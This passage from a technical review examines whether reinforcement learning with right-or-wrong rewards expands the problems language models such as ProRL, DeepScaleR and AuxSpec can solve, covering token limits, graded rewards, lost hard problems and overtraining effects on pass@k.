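ProRL v2 learned to fit its answers into a short token limit. Its reliability appears to fall because the problems it newly finishes are harder than the rest, but on problems that both it and its starting model finish, reliability rises by 2.3 points. QuestA and Polaris trained with long limits and finish less often than their starting models. On physics, both score below their starting models at 16,000 tokens, but neither scores below its starting model at the limit it was trained with.

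A tight token limit can also hide a loss of ability. Chen Yang tested DeepScaleR and its starting model on the same 1,000 problems under different limits. At 8,000 tokens, the starting model ran out of tokens on 31 percent of its attempts and DeepScaleR on 12 percent, and DeepScaleR still solved slightly more problems when each model had 64 attempts per problem. At 32,000 tokens, few attempts ran out, and DeepScaleR solved clearly fewer problems with 64 attempts. Some of the disagreement about pass@k may therefore come from differences in how long researchers let each model write.

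### Longer training and partial credit

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning substantially changes the set of problems a model can solve. According to Shan Yang, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged training expands it. The second version of ProRL trained for 3,000 steps on 136,000 tasks, including mathematics, programming, science and puzzles.

Later tests give this claim limited support. In Chen Yang's test, ProRL had the largest gain with one attempt per problem but scored below its starting model with 128. In Shan Yang's test, the starting model finished all eight attempts at some physics and MATH-500 problems and got every one wrong. ProRL v2 solved only three of those problems in at least half its attempts. But it produced two of the five new physics solutions that held up. Neither test covered puzzles, where longer training may have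 helped more.

The verdict also depends on how one treats unfinished attempts. If the starting model never solves a problem but runs out of tokens on at least one attempt, Shan Yang counts the trained model's gain as finishing or reliability. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach from 0.1 to 6.7 points. Yang gave the starting models 64,000 tokens on 84 such cases from ProRL v2 and two other models with short limits. They solved 37. On another 31, they finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and the trained model was right at least half the time on five of those. So most of the increase is probably not new ability, but some of it may be.

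*AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of new solutions. They trained models to turn a description of a programming task into a formal specification, a precise statement of what a correct program must do. A model with 27 billion parameters first learned from about 19,500 examples and then went through reinforcement learning, during which its pass@1 on 300 new problems rose from 18.7 to 65.7 percent. Within 256 attempts, the model after reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that it hadn't solved before, and failed to solve only one that it had solved before.

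A problem with a true pass rate of 0.1 percent has a 77 percent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the 33 occasionally. But although models before reinforcement learning usually overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts, this one did not. It solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the trained version solved in eight.

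AuxSpec used a graded reward instead of a pass-fail one. Each answer went through six stages of checks, and the reward for a failed answer depended on where it failed. For example, an answer got 0.1 if it failed to compile, 0.2 if it failed the test cases, and 1 if it passed everything. In 37 percent of the groups for writing specifications, no attempt passed every check. A right-or-wrong reward would have provided no training signal in these groups, but the graded reward provided one in 88 percent of them.

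Wang and colleagues also took 40 percent of each training batch from the model's own failed answers, which it had to repair using error messages or a judge's comments. Repairing an answer is often easier than writing one from scratch, so practicing repairs may have helped the model learn the harder task. The kind of task may matter too. The original model almost never wrote an acceptable specification, and it had only begun to learn how from examples covering a few thousand problems, whereas the models in Shan Yang's study had already had far more practice in mathematics.

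AuxSpec differs from the other studies in its reward, training tasks and subject, so we can't tell from its result which of these made new solutions possible. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves, but weak evidence that a pass-fail reward can. The multiplication experiments by Huang and colleagues are better evidence that it can. Right-or-wrong rewards were enough for a model to learn longer and longer products when the training set included every length in between.

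### Hard problems that disappear

In the first example, training lowered the pass rate on problem C from 1 percent to zero. Yue and colleagues found signs of the same effect in real models. After training, more problems had pass rates near 100 percent, but more also had pass rates of zero.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses occur on problems where right answers are possible but rare. A model trained on few attempts may settle on a wrong approach before it produces a right answer for the checker to reward.

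After training, models can still solve most of the problems they rarely solved before. Chen Yang looked at problems that the starting model solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts. When the trained model could still solve one of these, its success rate was typically two to seven times as high. But the trained model never solved 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the starting model could solve, and these accounted for the whole loss at large k. Outcomes can differ widely even between problems with the same initial success rate. The starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never.

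On the lost problems, the trained model nearly always finished its answer but kept giving the same wrong one, often the starting model's most common mistake. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gives the right answer 11 percent of the time, and training squares the probability of every answer, then rescales them to add up to 1. The right answer rises to 58 percent if the other 89 percent was spread evenly over 89 wrong answers, but falls to 1.5 percent if it was all on one wrong answer. Training that makes a model's most common answers more likely therefore helps on some hard problems and hurts on others that looked equally hard.

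Showing the model the first part of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens, failed to rescue most of the lost problems.

This is direct evidence that RLVR can make a model worse at some hard problems, though it improved on most of them. With supervised training, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model still outperformed the starting model even at 4,096 attempts, so further training doesn't have to cause this loss. But supervised training also gives the model solutions to copy, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the pass-fail reward caused the loss.

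### Practice on problems already solved

A model may become able to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model hadn't solved in 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during right-or-wrong training, mostly early on. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so pass@256 fell overall. A drop in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new.

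The model went through the same set of about 7,500 problems 20 times during training. The share of eight-answer groups with at least seven right answers rose from 16 percent at the start to 64 percent by the end. The table shows the effect of the last 15 passes.

| | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training problems | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| Pass@1 on two harder tests | 37.3% | 37.7% |
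| Pass@256 on the same two tests | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The extra practice made the model more reliable on its training problems but hardly improved its first attempts at new ones. The model also became unable to solve some problems that it could previously solve with many attempts.

Which problems are borderline depends on how many attempts the score allows. Raising a problem's pass rate from 50 to 90 percent adds 40 points to pass@1 but leaves pass@256 almost unchanged. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 percent hardly changes pass@1 but lifts pass@256 from 23 to 92 percent. Training that gives its largest updates to problems the model solves about half the time therefore suits pass@1 well but pass@256 badly.

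Chen and colleagues tested this by updating the model only on groups of one kind. When they used only groups with no right answers, penalizing every attempt, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two hard tests. When they used groups with more right answers, pass@256 tended to fall, sometimes further as the number of right answers increased. These results come from one model and one training set, but they suggest that much of the loss comes from continued training on problems the model has already learned to solve.

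Some of the loss may also be avoidable when the model is in use. With 256 attempts, Zhang and colleagues' mixture of two models solved 67.5 percent of the competition problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone. But the mixture ran both models at every token, so each attempt took more computation.

### Limits of before-and-after comparisons

None of these comparisons changes only the shape of the reward. The 20 models in Shan Yang's study also differ in their training problems, number of steps, token limits and methods. Those trained for longer did not tend to have greater reach, but the other differences make this weak evidence about what longer training would do for any one model.

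The models are also small and openly available, so the results may not hold for the largest ones. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more reach on the main physics set than any smaller model. For the largest, most of this disappeared when a more lenient judge accepted answers in other forms, so it is still unclear whether reach grows with size.

"Unsolved" always means unsolved in some number of attempts, and no finite number can show that a pass rate is exactly zero.

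When a model solves nothing new, the cause may also lie outside the reward. The starting models in Shan Yang's study had mostly learned from stronger models' solutions, which may have left fewer problems within reach. The study's main physics set also excluded problems that another model never solved, although reach was no more than 1.8 points on a harder set without this restriction. Silent groups are another possible explanation, but when Yue and colleagues made them rarer by raising the group size from 8 to 32, pass@k improved only slightly and the starting model still overtook the trained one.

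In a small experiment, Shan Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model that almost always failed many physics problems because it set them up wrongly. Yang provided the correct setup in several ways, including hints and a stronger model's solutions. The solutions raised the share of practiced problems that the model could solve from 12 to 59 percent. This gain did not noticeably carry over to new problems, where neither the solutions nor the hints clearly beat ordinary right-or-wrong training. The gain from ordinary training came almost entirely from finishing more answers. The experiment lasted at most 60 steps, and longer training might have done more.
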